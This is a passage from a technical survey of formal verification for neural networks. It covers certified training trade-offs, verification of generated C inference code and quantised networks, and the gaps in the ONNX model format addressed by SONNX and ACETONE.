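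The weights adapt surprisingly well. For the MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues tested at a radius of 0.3, intervals alone bounded the worst-case error rate at 8.21%, and the exact solver lowered this only to 8.05%. The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where intervals gave 55.9% and the solver gave 50.0% at a radius of 2/255.

### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

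Linear bounds are tighter than intervals, but networks trained on tighter bounds tend to have worse results. De Palma attributes the advantage of the loosest bounds to their relative smoothness and continuity. Training on linear bounds can also take hundreds of times as long as training on intervals, depending on the network, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*.

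The lower line for an unstable ReLU shows how a tighter bound can make training harder. A common rule gives the line a slope of 1 if the input range reaches further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. A tiny change to a weight can switch the slope and make the bound jump, and gradient steps work badly on a loss that jumps. Interval bounds involve no such choice and change continuously with the weights. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also cites a finding that interval training makes the network's bounds tighter as they pass from layer to layer, whereas training with other bounds does not.

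However, training can improve a network's interval bound without making the network more robust. In the running example, suppose training can change only the weight on x₁, which is 1 in both hidden units and must stay equal in both. If training halves this weight, the hidden values vary less with x₁ and the interval bound on m rises from −0.1 to 0, which makes the network easier to verify. But the margin at the centre falls from 0.3 to 0.2, and the true minimum over the square falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so the network is slightly less robust.

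Newer methods therefore combine interval bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP uses the loss

α · L(interval bound) + (1 − α) · L(attack),

where the attack is the worst input that a gradient search finds. The true worst-case loss always lies between the two. In the running example, the search reaches m = 0.1, where the loss is 0.644, and the interval loss is 0.744. With α = 0.1 the mix is 0.654. SABR, another method, computes intervals for a smaller box around the point that the attack found. Both allow the network more freedom than pure interval training, but their losses are no longer ceilings. The proof has to come from a verifier with branch-and-bound after training, so these methods prepare a network for the check and do not replace it.

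### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Networks that are easy to verify usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Researchers report both their ordinary accuracy on test images and their certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change to the image alters the answer.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) provide the most systematic recent comparison in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. For each method and benchmark, they tried 300 settings of the training program and verified the best resulting networks with α,β-CROWN. The table lists some of the best trade-offs they found. Tiny ImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

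| Images | Largest change per pixel | Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | Interval bounds | 98.5% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SABR | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Interval bounds | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | SABR | 42.1% | 27.4% |
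| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

Training for a certificate lowers accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but MNIST is an easy problem. Ordinary training has produced CIFAR-10 networks with more than 95% accuracy for years. Compared with those, training for a certificate lowers accuracy by at least 13 percentage points for pixel changes of up to 2/255, and by about 40 points for changes of up to 8/255. A change of 8/255 is only about 3% of a pixel's range.

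The figures in the table are also somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by their results on the test images. This is common in the field, but they call it clearly problematic. When they used held-out training data to choose the settings instead, the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

Defenders of certified training reply that an ordinary network's accuracy means little if small changes to the input can occur in service. Gowal and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 83% of the test images correctly, but under an attack at 8/255 it misclassified all of them. This argument is good where someone may tamper with the input, but weaker for a camera that mostly records ordinary scenes, where the accuracy lost to certified training causes errors every day.

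A second reply is that part of the drop in accuracy comes from poor tuning. For CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals in the hidden layers and a linear bound at the output, an earlier benchmark had reported 67.6% ordinary and 57.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. With better settings, Kaulen and colleagues reached 76.3% and 60.9%. One reason for the difference was that later researchers had dropped the crucial gradual transition from the ordinary to the worst-case loss. Tuning on the test images may account for some of the nearly nine-point gain in ordinary accuracy, but probably not all of it.

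Tuning has helped much less at larger radii. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.0% of the test images in 2018, and the best figure in the table is 35.4%. Plain interval training is still among the best methods at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

Other researchers try to recover accuracy with a teacher, a second network that has already had adversarial training. The teacher is more accurate than a certified network but hard to verify. De Palma trains the certified network to match the values the teacher computes just before its last layer. Melis and colleagues train it to match the teacher's class probabilities instead. They give the teacher the original image and the certified network an attacked version, and add the interval loss to keep the certified network verifiable. In a like-for-like comparison, matching the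 probabilities gave certified accuracy up to 5.4 percentage points higher than matching the values before the last layer. De Palma also reports significant improvements from teachers, but describes the ordinary accuracy of certified networks as far from ideal.

These replies make certified training plausible for very small perturbations, where the gap has narrowed, but not at 8/255. A classifier trained for perturbations of that size is wrong on almost half of ordinary photographs, which makes it unfit for use in a vehicle, whatever one can prove about it.

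### Turning a written property into a loss

Interval-bound training, as Gowal and colleagues use it, requires certain weighted sums of the outputs to stay below a limit. This covers robustness, but many rules have a more complicated structure. The ACAS Xu rule about an intruder directly ahead requires at least one of the four other scores to be lower than the score for "clear of conflict". Rules can also contain "if" and "and".

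Differentiable logics translate such rules into a loss. They replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, which gradient steps can raise gradually. In Gödel fuzzy logic, for example, "A and B" has the smaller of the two degrees, and "A or B" has the larger. "If A then B" has degree 1 when A's degree is below B's, and otherwise has B's degree.

Suppose that the four comparisons in the ACAS Xu rule have degrees of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 for some input. The rule then has degree 0.4, the highest of the four. If the loss is 1 minus the degree, it is 0.6, and a gradient step lowers it by raising the degree of the comparison that is closest to being true. The training program multiplies this loss by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary loss. Vehicle, a language for writing network properties, can produce such a loss automatically.

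A low loss of this kind does not prove that the rule holds, because the program can evaluate the loss only at particular points of a region. It usually runs a gradient search for the point that violates the rule most, and this search can miss violations, just as an attack can. Even a loss of zero means only that the search found no violations near the training examples. The interval loss, by contrast, bounds the whole box.

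Cordeiro and colleagues call differentiable logics the weakest form of property-based training for this reason. They say interval-bound and certified training give stronger guarantees but can express fewer properties. They also point to cases in which the loss and the verifier's query expressed different properties, even for robustness. For example, a loss may reward a network whose outputs move by no more than a small amount, while the verifier checks whether the class stays the same. If the margin is close to zero, even a very small movement can change the class.

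### A model car on a LEGO road

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to use a differentiable logic and a verifier together. The team, from Maynooth University in Ireland, built a track from LEGO road plates for a JetBot, a small robot car with a camera and an onboard NVIDIA computer. They placed the car at various positions, took 385 pictures and marked the centre of the path in each. The network had to output the two coordinates of that point, so it was not a classifier.

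To keep verification manageable, they reduced the pictures to 112 × 112 grey pixels and used a network with about 234,000 parameters. It had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, and three ordinary layers. The property was robustness, meaning that if no pixel changes by more than ε, neither coordinate may move by more than δ.

The experiment compared two training runs of the same network, each with 100 passes through the data. The first run used only the prediction error. The second added a loss from Gödel logic, evaluated at the worst point that a gradient search found, and a program adjusted λ automatically. The second network satisfied the constraint far more often than the first and made better predictions on attacked images.

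Verification mostly failed. α,β-CROWN could not handle the team's task without modification because it expected a classifier. The team then tried DNNV, a framework that gives access to several verifiers, and managed to install four of them. Reluplex and another tool rejected the network because it contained unsupported operations, nnenum stopped with an error, and ERAN returned "unknown".

Only NNV produced numbers. It computed ranges for the two outputs around one test picture:

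| Change per pixel (ε) | Training | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Data only | 9–107 | 19–97 |
| 0.001 | Data and constraint | 8–107 | 15–97 |
| 0.01 | Both networks | 1–112 | 1–112 |

At ε = 0.01 the range covers the entire picture, so the bound excludes nothing. At ε = 0.001 it excludes only the edges. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The network trained with the constraint has slightly wider ranges than the other network.

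Bukhari and colleagues take the wide ranges as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but the ranges may equally come from loose bounds. The second network's good results on attacked images suggest that loose bounds are at least part of the explanation. Training with the logic loss improved the network's behaviour at the points the search found, but it did not reward tight bounds. An interval loss would have rewarded them, but the team did not try one.

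Some of the difficulty arose before training began. The network contained max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values, and ended in tanh, a smooth function that limits the output to between −1 and 1. Many verifiers did not support these operations. A team that wants a proof therefore has to choose its verifier first, then design the network using layers that the verifier supports.

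## The case for checking the program that runs

Certified training and a verifier can together produce a proof about the exported model, but the device runs a program that rounds numbers, calls library functions and reads weights from memory. The ONNX file does not specify most of these details. Some researchers therefore want to verify the inference code itself. Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally "verify the actual programs, and not their idealised descriptions", but would equally accept a method that carries a guarantee over from the description to the program.

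Errors in converting numbers between types contributed to the loss of a $370 million rocket and to the deaths of soldiers when an air-defence missile failed (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*). Neither system contained a neural network, but neural-network code consists almost entirely of arithmetic.

### From Keras or ONNX to plain C

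Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) note in *NeuroCodeBench* that TensorFlow and PyTorch mix several languages and interpret part of the program as it runs, which makes their code easy to test but unsuitable for automatic verification.

keras2c and onnx2c are converters intended for microcontrollers. Both write a neural network as ordinary C, keras2c from a Keras model and onnx2c from an ONNX file. The weights become constant arrays, and a typical layer becomes two nested loops. The outer loop goes through the outputs, and the inner loop multiplies each input by its weight and adds the product to a running sum. The C code therefore specifies the order of the additions, which the ONNX format does not.

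The user then writes a short main function that states the property. The running example is too small to need loops, so its main function could contain the whole network:

```c
float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
__VERIFIER_assume(x1 >= 0.5f && x1 <= 0.7f);
__VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= 0.3f && x2 <= 0.5f);
float h1 = fmaxf(x1 + x2, 0.0f);
float h2 = fmaxf(x1 - x2, 0.0f);
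float m = (h1 - h2) - 0.5f;
if (!(m > 0.0f)) reach_error();
```

The first two lines let each input be any 32-bit number, and the next two restrict the inputs to the square. The property holds if no permitted input makes the program call `reach_error`.

The last line tests `!(m > 0)` instead of `m <= 0` because m could be NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation such as infinity divided by infinity. Both `m > 0` and `m <= 0` are false for NaN, so only `!(m > 0)` detects it.

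### From C to a logical formula

ESBMC and CBMC, two verifiers for C programs, use bounded model checking, which examines every run of a program up to a fixed length. The verifier first unrolls each loop by copying its body once per pass. The inner loop of a layer with 64 inputs always runs 64 times, so 64 copies cover the whole loop.

Next, the verifier gives every computed value its own name, which turns the program into a list of equations. For the running example they are

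a = x₁ ⊕ x₂, b = x₁ ⊖ x₂

h₁ = max(a, 0), h₂ = max(b, 0)

m = (h₁ ⊖ h₂) ⊖ 0.5

where the circled signs stand for 32-bit addition and subtraction, including the rounding. The verifier adds the limits on the inputs and the negation of the property, then asks a solver whether all of these statements can be true together. If they cannot, the property holds for each of the roughly 22 trillion input pairs. If they can, the solver returns the exact bits of a counterexample. In this program rounding moves m by less than a millionth, and the smallest margin in exact arithmetic is 0.1, so the property survives.

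Rounded operations account for most of the computation in bit-level verification. A verifier that works with real numbers represents the multiplication of an input by a fixed weight as a single linear term. A bit-level formula has to describe how the processor multiplies two 24-bit significands (the digits of a floating-point number) using up to 576 one-bit products, adds those products, adjusts the exponent and rounds the result. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs contains 4,096 such multiplications.

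Calls to the mathematical library are a separate problem, because the code of functions such as `expf` and `tanhf` is not part of the program. The verifier can include a particular library's source code or allow the function to return any value in a plausible range. CBMC mostly does the latter and lets a cosine, for example, be any number from −1 to 1. This can produce counterexamples that no real library would cause. Manino and colleagues also point out that the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of these functions to each implementation, so a property can be true with one library and false with another.

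### Faults that a check of the model cannot find

Rounding can break a property that is provably true of real numbers. In real arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. But Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The exact value of 1 + x in the second case is 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers are spaced further apart above 16 than just below it, and the computer rounds the sum up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator slightly too large and the result slightly too small. An error this small matters only if the margin is extremely thin or the property itself is about whether the function increases or decreases.

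Overflow can do more damage. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose a program computes tanh(x) from the textbook formula (exp(2x) − 1) / (exp(2x) + 1). At x = 45, exp(90) is about 1.2 × 10³⁹, so the program stores infinity, divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN. The correct answer is almost exactly 1. If NaN spreads to all the scores, code that compares each score with the best so far never finds a higher one, and the classifier returns the first class on its list. A verifier that works with real numbers cannot find this fault, because real numbers have no maximum.

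A C program can also read past the end of an array because of one wrong index, an error that checking the exported model cannot reveal because the model does not represent memory. Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro (2024), in *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*, made small automatic changes to 505 neural-network programs to produce 81,129 variants. They ran ESBMC on 25,952 of these, with a limit of 300 seconds each, to look for invalid memory accesses and similar errors. Many runs ended without an answer, but ESBMC settled a sizeable share. It found such errors far more easily than it could prove properties of a network's outputs, probably because the memory locations a layer reads seldom depend on the values it computes.

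### NeuroCodeBench 2.0

The 2025 study by Manino and colleagues is the most thorough test of whether software verifiers can prove properties of neural-network code. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, each with one property to check, which is true in 450 programs and false in 462. For functions of one variable, the team found the right answer by trying every 32-bit input. For most of the other programs, the answer follows from how the team built them.

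The last two categories consist of networks from the 2022 VNN-COMP, which the team translated to C with onnx2c. The team replayed the published counterexamples in C and dropped two of the 208 false properties because none of the counterexamples for those two worked in C. For the 125 true properties, the team had to trust the verifiers, which had proved them for real numbers.

The eight verifiers each had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores per program. The team used the versions and settings that their developers had submitted to SV-COMP 2024, the main competition for software verifiers.

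| Verifier | Correct proofs | Correct counterexamples | Wrong answers | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3% and none for 86%. CBMC has by far the most correct answers, but most of them are counterexamples. ESBMC has the most proofs, 76, but that is only 17% of the programs whose property is true. All the authors help develop ESBMC, though they ran it without changes.

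The wrong answers from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were all false alarms. An engineer can detect a false alarm by running the program on the input the tool reports, but Pinaka doesn't report one. PeSCo's ten errors are more dangerous because it classified faulty programs as safe.

The results for the two best tools show how quickly the task becomes harder:

| What the program contains | Programs | ESBMC correct | CBMC correct | CBMC wrong |
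|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical function | 58 | 25 | 22 | 33 |
| An activation function | 57 | 27 | 23 | 33 |
| A single layer | 86 | 72 | 69 | 7 |
| A network with a built-in limit on how fast its output can change | 108 | 16 | 55 | 0 |
| A network that encodes a logic puzzle | 96 | 16 | 41 | 24 |
| A network that approximates a polynomial | 96 | 6 | 45 | 0 |
| A Hopfield network, which corrects errors in a list of signs | 80 | 0 | 36 | 24 |
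| A controller trained by trial and error | 296 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| A network that estimates probability densities | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team suspected that missing library code caused many of the errors, so it added the source of MUSL, an open-source C library, to the programs. CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct ones. ESBMC did slightly worse, with 147 correct answers and three wrong ones, and PeSCo's errors rose from 10 to 45. Supplying the library removes many false alarms for some tools but gives every tool more code to analyse.

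The tools were even less reliable before the first version of the benchmark appeared in 2023. Manino and colleagues then tested six verifiers on 607 properties, and all six gave many wrong answers. Developers fixed a large share of these errors before the 2024 competition.

On the new benchmark, the 2023 version of ESBMC gave 436 correct and 295 wrong answers, including 210 that reported a faulty program as safe. Its developers traced a jump in such errors to a bug in its implementation of one proof method, which nobody had noticed until the first benchmark appeared. The 2024 version gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Some of the earlier correct answers were probably luck, because a tool that reports "safe" too readily is right about many programs that happen to be safe. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and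 no wrong ones.

### Quantised networks

Integer arithmetic avoids part of this difficulty because a quantised network rounds mainly once per layer. A verifier that models this rounding and the clamp correctly works with the same integers as the device.

If the running example uses a scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0, the square contains only 21 × 21 = 441 input pairs, so one could try them all. The margin is 2q₂ − 50 steps of 0.01, where q₂ runs from 30 to 50, so it is always at least 10 steps. Larger networks still need a solver, because a small greyscale image with 784 pixels, each of which may stay the same or move one step up or down, has about 10³⁷⁴ variants.

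Quantised networks also need their own proof. According to *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), quantisation can make a robust network lose its robustness or a non-robust one gain it.

One way to obtain such a proof is to use bit-vector logic, which represents each integer as a row of bits and each addition or multiplication as a circuit. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) explains that the linear methods that work for real-valued networks are poorly suited to quantised ones, because a quantised ReLU is a step function whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. The paper also describes earlier work in which bit-vector solvers handled small networks after the researchers reordered the sums, which doesn't change the result with integers.

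Integer programming, the other main method, searches for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, express the rounding of a number a to an integer y as

y − a ≤ 0.5 and a − y ≤ 0.5 − ε,

where ε is a tiny positive constant. For a = 63.7, only y = 64 satisfies both. Additional variables that can only be 0 or 1 describe the clamp.

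Huang and colleagues say theirs is the first formal method to capture the quantisation scheme of PyTorch and TensorFlow precisely. But their inequalities round 2.5 up to 3, whereas a kernel that rounds ties to the nearest even integer would give 2, so the inequalities have to use the same rounding rule as the kernel.

QVIP, the first verifier to use integer programming in this way, was about a hundred times faster than the best bit-vector tool. It handled pixel changes of up to 30 steps on networks with 858 to 894 neurons that classify small greyscale images. That count includes the 784 input pixels and, apparently, ten outputs, leaving 64 to 100 hidden neurons. Huang and colleagues report handling networks more than twice as large as any that earlier methods had handled. Their tool first searches for a counterexample and computes bounds, and uses the slow exact solver only if these steps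 don't settle the question.

Bounding the effect of quantisation may also be enough. If a verifier proves that the original network's margin is at least 0.1 and another tool proves that quantisation changes the margin by at most 0.05, the quantised margin is at least 0.05. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes sound bounds of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks. Its simpler method was nearly 300 times faster on average than the older method used for comparison. A slower version gave error ranges about 70–85% narrower for the two smallest input regions, but the older method gave narrower ranges for larger regions. This approach can reuse proofs about the exported model, but it works only if the margin is larger than the error bound.

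### The objection about size

Researchers who check exported models object that software verifiers cannot yet handle networks of useful size. Manino and colleagues largely agree, putting the practical limit for software verifiers at 64 to 512 neurons, whereas verifiers for exported models can handle more than a million.

Their detailed results are even less encouraging, because among the networks with a built-in limit on their output, ESBMC completed proofs only for those with four neurons per layer. Those networks have fewer than 80 parameters, while VGG-16, the largest network in VNN-COMP, has 138 million.

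The logic puzzles allow a rough comparison on similar problems. In VNN-COMP 2025, three tools solved every puzzle in a set with up to 100 variables. ESBMC solved all the puzzles with five variables, four of the twelve with eight variables, and none of the larger ones.

Defenders of software verification reply that a proof in exact arithmetic does not cover the program, however small the rounding error, since an attacker can exploit rounding or the order of operations. This reply is strongest when the margin is close to zero. In the running example, the margin is more than 100,000 times larger than the rounding error, and a simple bound on that error would extend the proof to the program.

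They also point out that many networks on microcontrollers are small. But the controllers in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 have only two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, and seven of the eight tools solved none of the 296 tasks involving them.

The gap may come from the tools rather than the problem. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that verifying a quantised network with fixed precision is NP-complete, just as it is for a real-valued network. It traces many researchers' belief that quantised networks are fundamentally harder to verify to a misreading of a 2021 paper. That paper's result concerns a richer kind of query, which specifies the number format separately and can refer to individual bits.

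General-purpose software verifiers also lack the linear bounds and the branching on ReLUs that made verifiers for exported models fast. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt these methods to floating-point code. The methods may not work as well there, even though the two verification problems are equally hard in the worst case. Progress is not guaranteed either, since ESBMC fell from 231 correct answers to 114.

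For now, software verifiers are more useful for parts of the program than for whole networks. They can look for memory errors and check small layers, while a verifier for exported models checks the property of the complete network. Checking the C code helps only if the device runs that code. If a team ships a .tflite file, the device runs LiteRT's kernels, and a proof about onnx2c's C code does not apply to those kernels.

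## The case for a precise model format and traceable code

A team can generate readable C code from the trained model and run it on the device, but it must then show that the code computes what the model computed. Aviation standards address a similar problem by expecting engineers to trace every line of source code back to a written requirement, so that a reviewer can find the reason for each line. For a neural network, the requirement would be the file that the training team gives the implementation team, so tracing works only if that file has exactly one meaning.

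### What ONNX and VNN-LIB leave open

ONNX is the obvious candidate for this file. Its specification defines the graph, the data types and the rules for connecting nodes. Each operator has a version number, and its meaning may not change once the maintainers declare it stable. But the specification is deliberately neutral about how a model is run, and separate documents define what the operators mean. The entry for convolution has one sentence saying that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output, followed by a prose description of the settings.

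A small example shows how much can depend on those settings. A one-dimensional convolution slides a short row of weights along the input and computes a weighted sum at each stop. Take the input (1, 2, 3, 4), the weights (1, 2, 1) and a stride of 2, which means that the weights move two places at a time. Suppose the designer also chooses "same" padding, which adds enough zeros at the edges for the output to have exactly half as many numbers as the input. One zero is enough, but it can go at either end:

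| Position of the zero | First window | Second window | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 4, 0) | (8, 11) |
| Start | (0, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 4) | (4, 12) |

If the margin is twice the first output minus the second, it is 5 in one case and −4 in the other, so the classifier gives a different answer. TensorFlow puts the zero at the end. PyTorch programs usually add one zero at each end, which here gives the same output as a single zero at the start. ONNX has settings for both choices, so a correct converter can preserve the original padding. A converter's mistake is hard to catch because both outputs have the same length. According to *TorchLean* (2026), many failures in deep-learning software come from ordinary errors, including wrong padding conventions and wrong assumptions about data layout in memory.

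ONNX also doesn't specify the order of additions. Suppose the three products in a window are 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. In 32-bit floating point, numbers of that size are 8 apart, so adding from left to right loses the 1 and gives 0. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Real networks seldom contain such extreme values.

A third gap is the handling of numbers that do not fit their type. In signed 8-bit integers, 127 + 1 gives 127 on hardware that clamps and −128 on hardware that wraps around. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ONNX file records each tensor's type but does not define the result of such an overflow. The paper adds that even the mathematical definitions of the operators sometimes lack critical details.

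The format's existing rules are not reliably enforced either. According to ONNX's security notes, loading a file does not run the validity checker, and a file that passes the check can still contain nodes that break the specification.

VNN-LIB, the language for properties, has further gaps. In its original version, a query declares the network's inputs and outputs as real numbers, even if the ONNX file declares them as 32-bit floating point. The inputs form one flat list, so the verifier has to rely on a convention outside the query for the order in which a colour image's rows, columns and colours are flattened. In both versions, the operators get their meaning from ONNX, so two verifiers that interpret a convolution differently can give opposite answers to the same query, even if neither reasons incorrectly.

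### SONNX and its verified operators

SONNX (Safe ONNX), a working group within the ONNX community, is trying to close these gaps. Its members include Airbus, Thales, the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the software company Critical Software. The group is writing a safety-related profile, a restricted version of ONNX with stricter definitions. In *SONNX*, Jenn (2026) says the group aims to meet industrial and safety-critical requirements without diverging from the standard. A model that follows the profile should therefore still be an ordinary ONNX file.

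The group specifies each operator in words, as a formula and through examples, and lists the restrictions on its inputs and settings. For the convolution above, a formula that leaves no doubt about the padding is

y[j] = Σₖ w[k] · x[2j + k − p],

where counting starts at 0, k runs from 0 to 2, p is the number of zeros at the start, and x is 0 outside the input. With p = 0 the output is (8, 11), and with p = 1 it is (4, 12).

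*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code released with a paper for a 2026 symposium on AI verification, adds proofs to such specifications. It uses Why3, a platform that turns claims about a program into logical statements and passes them to automatic solvers. Each operator is described formally by an abstract definition, which is a mathematical function on tensors, and by a concrete program with loops and arrays that C can represent. The proof shows that the program refines the abstract definition, meaning that for every permitted input it computes a result the definition allows. Why3 then generates C code from the program.

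Adding two tensors with two rows and three columns shows what such a proof involves. In the abstract definition, each entry of the result is the sum of the two corresponding entries. A C program stores each tensor as six consecutive numbers, with the entry in row i and column j at position 3i + j. The proof must show that the loop fills all six positions, adds matching entries and never reads past the end of an array. For a convolution, the positions also depend on the stride and the padding, which people and converters tend to get wrong.

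These proofs still depend on a trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct but is not itself proved. It includes Why3, the solvers, the step that generates the C code, and the compiler that translates that code for the device. Some proofs also need manual steps in Why3's editor, so extending the work to new operators is not automatic.

The repository's guide names addition, the sigmoid function, convolution and matrix multiplication among the operators. It also includes a specification of logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer. By comparison, ONNX defined 193 operators when *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) appeared. The verification tool described there supports only some of them.

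A companion paper covers the graph that connects the operators. An ONNX graph with two independent branches does not determine which branch runs first, so the formal definition allows any order that respects the connections. According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, the researchers proved that a concrete implementation is deterministic and agrees with this definition. The company proposes using the verified code as a reference for testing. A team would run its fast code and the reference on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This check is much weaker than a proof about the fast code, but it gives testers trustworthy outputs to compare against.

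SONNX is still at an early stage. Jenn's 2026 talk presented initial results, and Critical Software's account describes research papers rather than a finished profile that a manufacturer could use.

### How closely must the program match the model?

Even a perfect specification leaves open how far the deployed program may deviate from it. Valot and colleagues, who work at Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, address this for aircraft. A draft aviation standard places a "machine learning model description" between training and implementation. They define it as a stored model with a defined meaning and without anything that only training needs, such as the loss. It can have four levels of detail:

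| Level | What the description adds |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical function, in exact arithmetic |
| SL1 | The number types, and what happens when a result does not fit |
| SL2 | The order of all elementary operations, and the approximations used for functions such as exp |
| SL3 | The use of the hardware, including registers, rounding mode and combined multiply-add instructions |

Valot and colleagues place ONNX at SL0, with reservations. The trained model, running on a particular computer, has a definite behaviour at SL3. If the deployed program matches the model at that level, the two give identical outputs, and every result about the model's outputs also holds for the program. But to achieve this, a team would have to reconstruct the inner workings of one version of Keras or PyTorch and reproduce them on an aircraft processor. They consider that very costly, especially as the frameworks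 change regularly. The opposite approach is to ignore the trained model's results and repeat all the tests on the device.

They propose a tolerance instead. Let f be the true value, f₁ the trained model's output and f₂ the deployed program's output. M is some measure of error on the test set, such as the average, and R is the largest acceptable value. The training team keeps a reserve g, and the implementation team has to stay within a deviation ε, chosen so that

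M(f, f₁) ≤ R − g and max |f₁ − f₂| ≤ ε ⇒ M(f, f₂) ≤ R.

If M is the largest error, the program's error is at most the model's error plus the program's deviation from the model. If the model's largest error is 0.55 and the limit is 1.0, the program can deviate from the model by up to 0.45. The implementation team can check this against the model's outputs, without the true values.

If each of a classifier's scores deviates by at most ε, the margin changes by at most 2ε. The running example has a margin of at least 0.1, so any deviation below 0.05 leaves its predicted class unchanged. Valot and colleagues apply this idea to a whole test set by computing the lowest accuracy that each of several values of ε could cause.

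The networks in their two case studies estimate numbers instead of choosing classes. One estimates a helicopter's weight from a sequence of 16 measurements of 20 quantities, using LSTM layers, which carry information from one step of the sequence to the next. The other has three ordinary layers and estimates the loads on an aircraft. A converter exported both networks from Keras to ONNX. The team then generated C code and ran it on a PowerPC processor designed for embedded systems. They tried lower precisions on an ordinary server.

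| | Weight | Loads |
|---|---|---|
| Test samples | 4,288 | 2,000 |
| Permitted deviation | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| Largest deviation, C code in 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| Largest deviation, standard 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Largest deviation, 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Largest deviation, 14-bit integers | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Largest deviation, 12-bit integers | 0.02 | 0.03 |

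The C code's deviations were more than 10,000 times smaller than the limits, and both networks also passed with standard 16-bit floating point and with 16-bit integers. Both failed with 12-bit integers and with bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format that keeps fewer digits. Valot and colleagues list the loads network as failing with bfloat16 and with 14-bit integers, although the printed deviation of 0.01 in both cases is below the limit of 0.015. Perhaps they cut off the remaining digits.

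The limits are too loose. The strictest ones come from R², a measure of how much of the variation in the true values a network explains, and are calculated as if the mean squared error could rise by at most ε² + 2ε|b|, where b is the model's average error. Positive and negative errors cancel in that average. For example, if a model is off by +1 on one sample and −1 on another, b is 0. If the program pushes each output 0.1 further in the wrong direction, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.21, but the formula allows for a rise of only 0.01. Replacing |b| with the average size of the errors gives a valid bound. With the published figures, this lowers the limit to about 0.003 for both networks. The 32-bit C code still passes easily, but the weight estimator in 16-bit floating point is borderline.

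The largest deviation in the table comes from the test samples, and another input could produce a larger one. Valot and colleagues suggest that future work might prove that the limit holds for all inputs. Until then, their method supports a claim about average performance better than a claim that a property holds everywhere in a region.

### How ACETONE generates C code

One of the generators in that experiment was ACETONE, which De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues (2022) designed for safety-critical systems. It accepts trained networks from Keras, ONNX and other formats, provided that data flows only from input to output. ACETONE orders the layers so that each runs after the layers it depends on. It then fills in a C template for each layer and writes the results one after another into a single function. A comment marks where each layer begins, so a reviewer can trace a block of code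 to the corresponding node in the model.

The program reserves fixed arrays for the layers' outputs in advance instead of requesting memory as it runs, so it cannot fail during a flight for lack of free memory. The sizes of the layers determine how many times each loop repeats.

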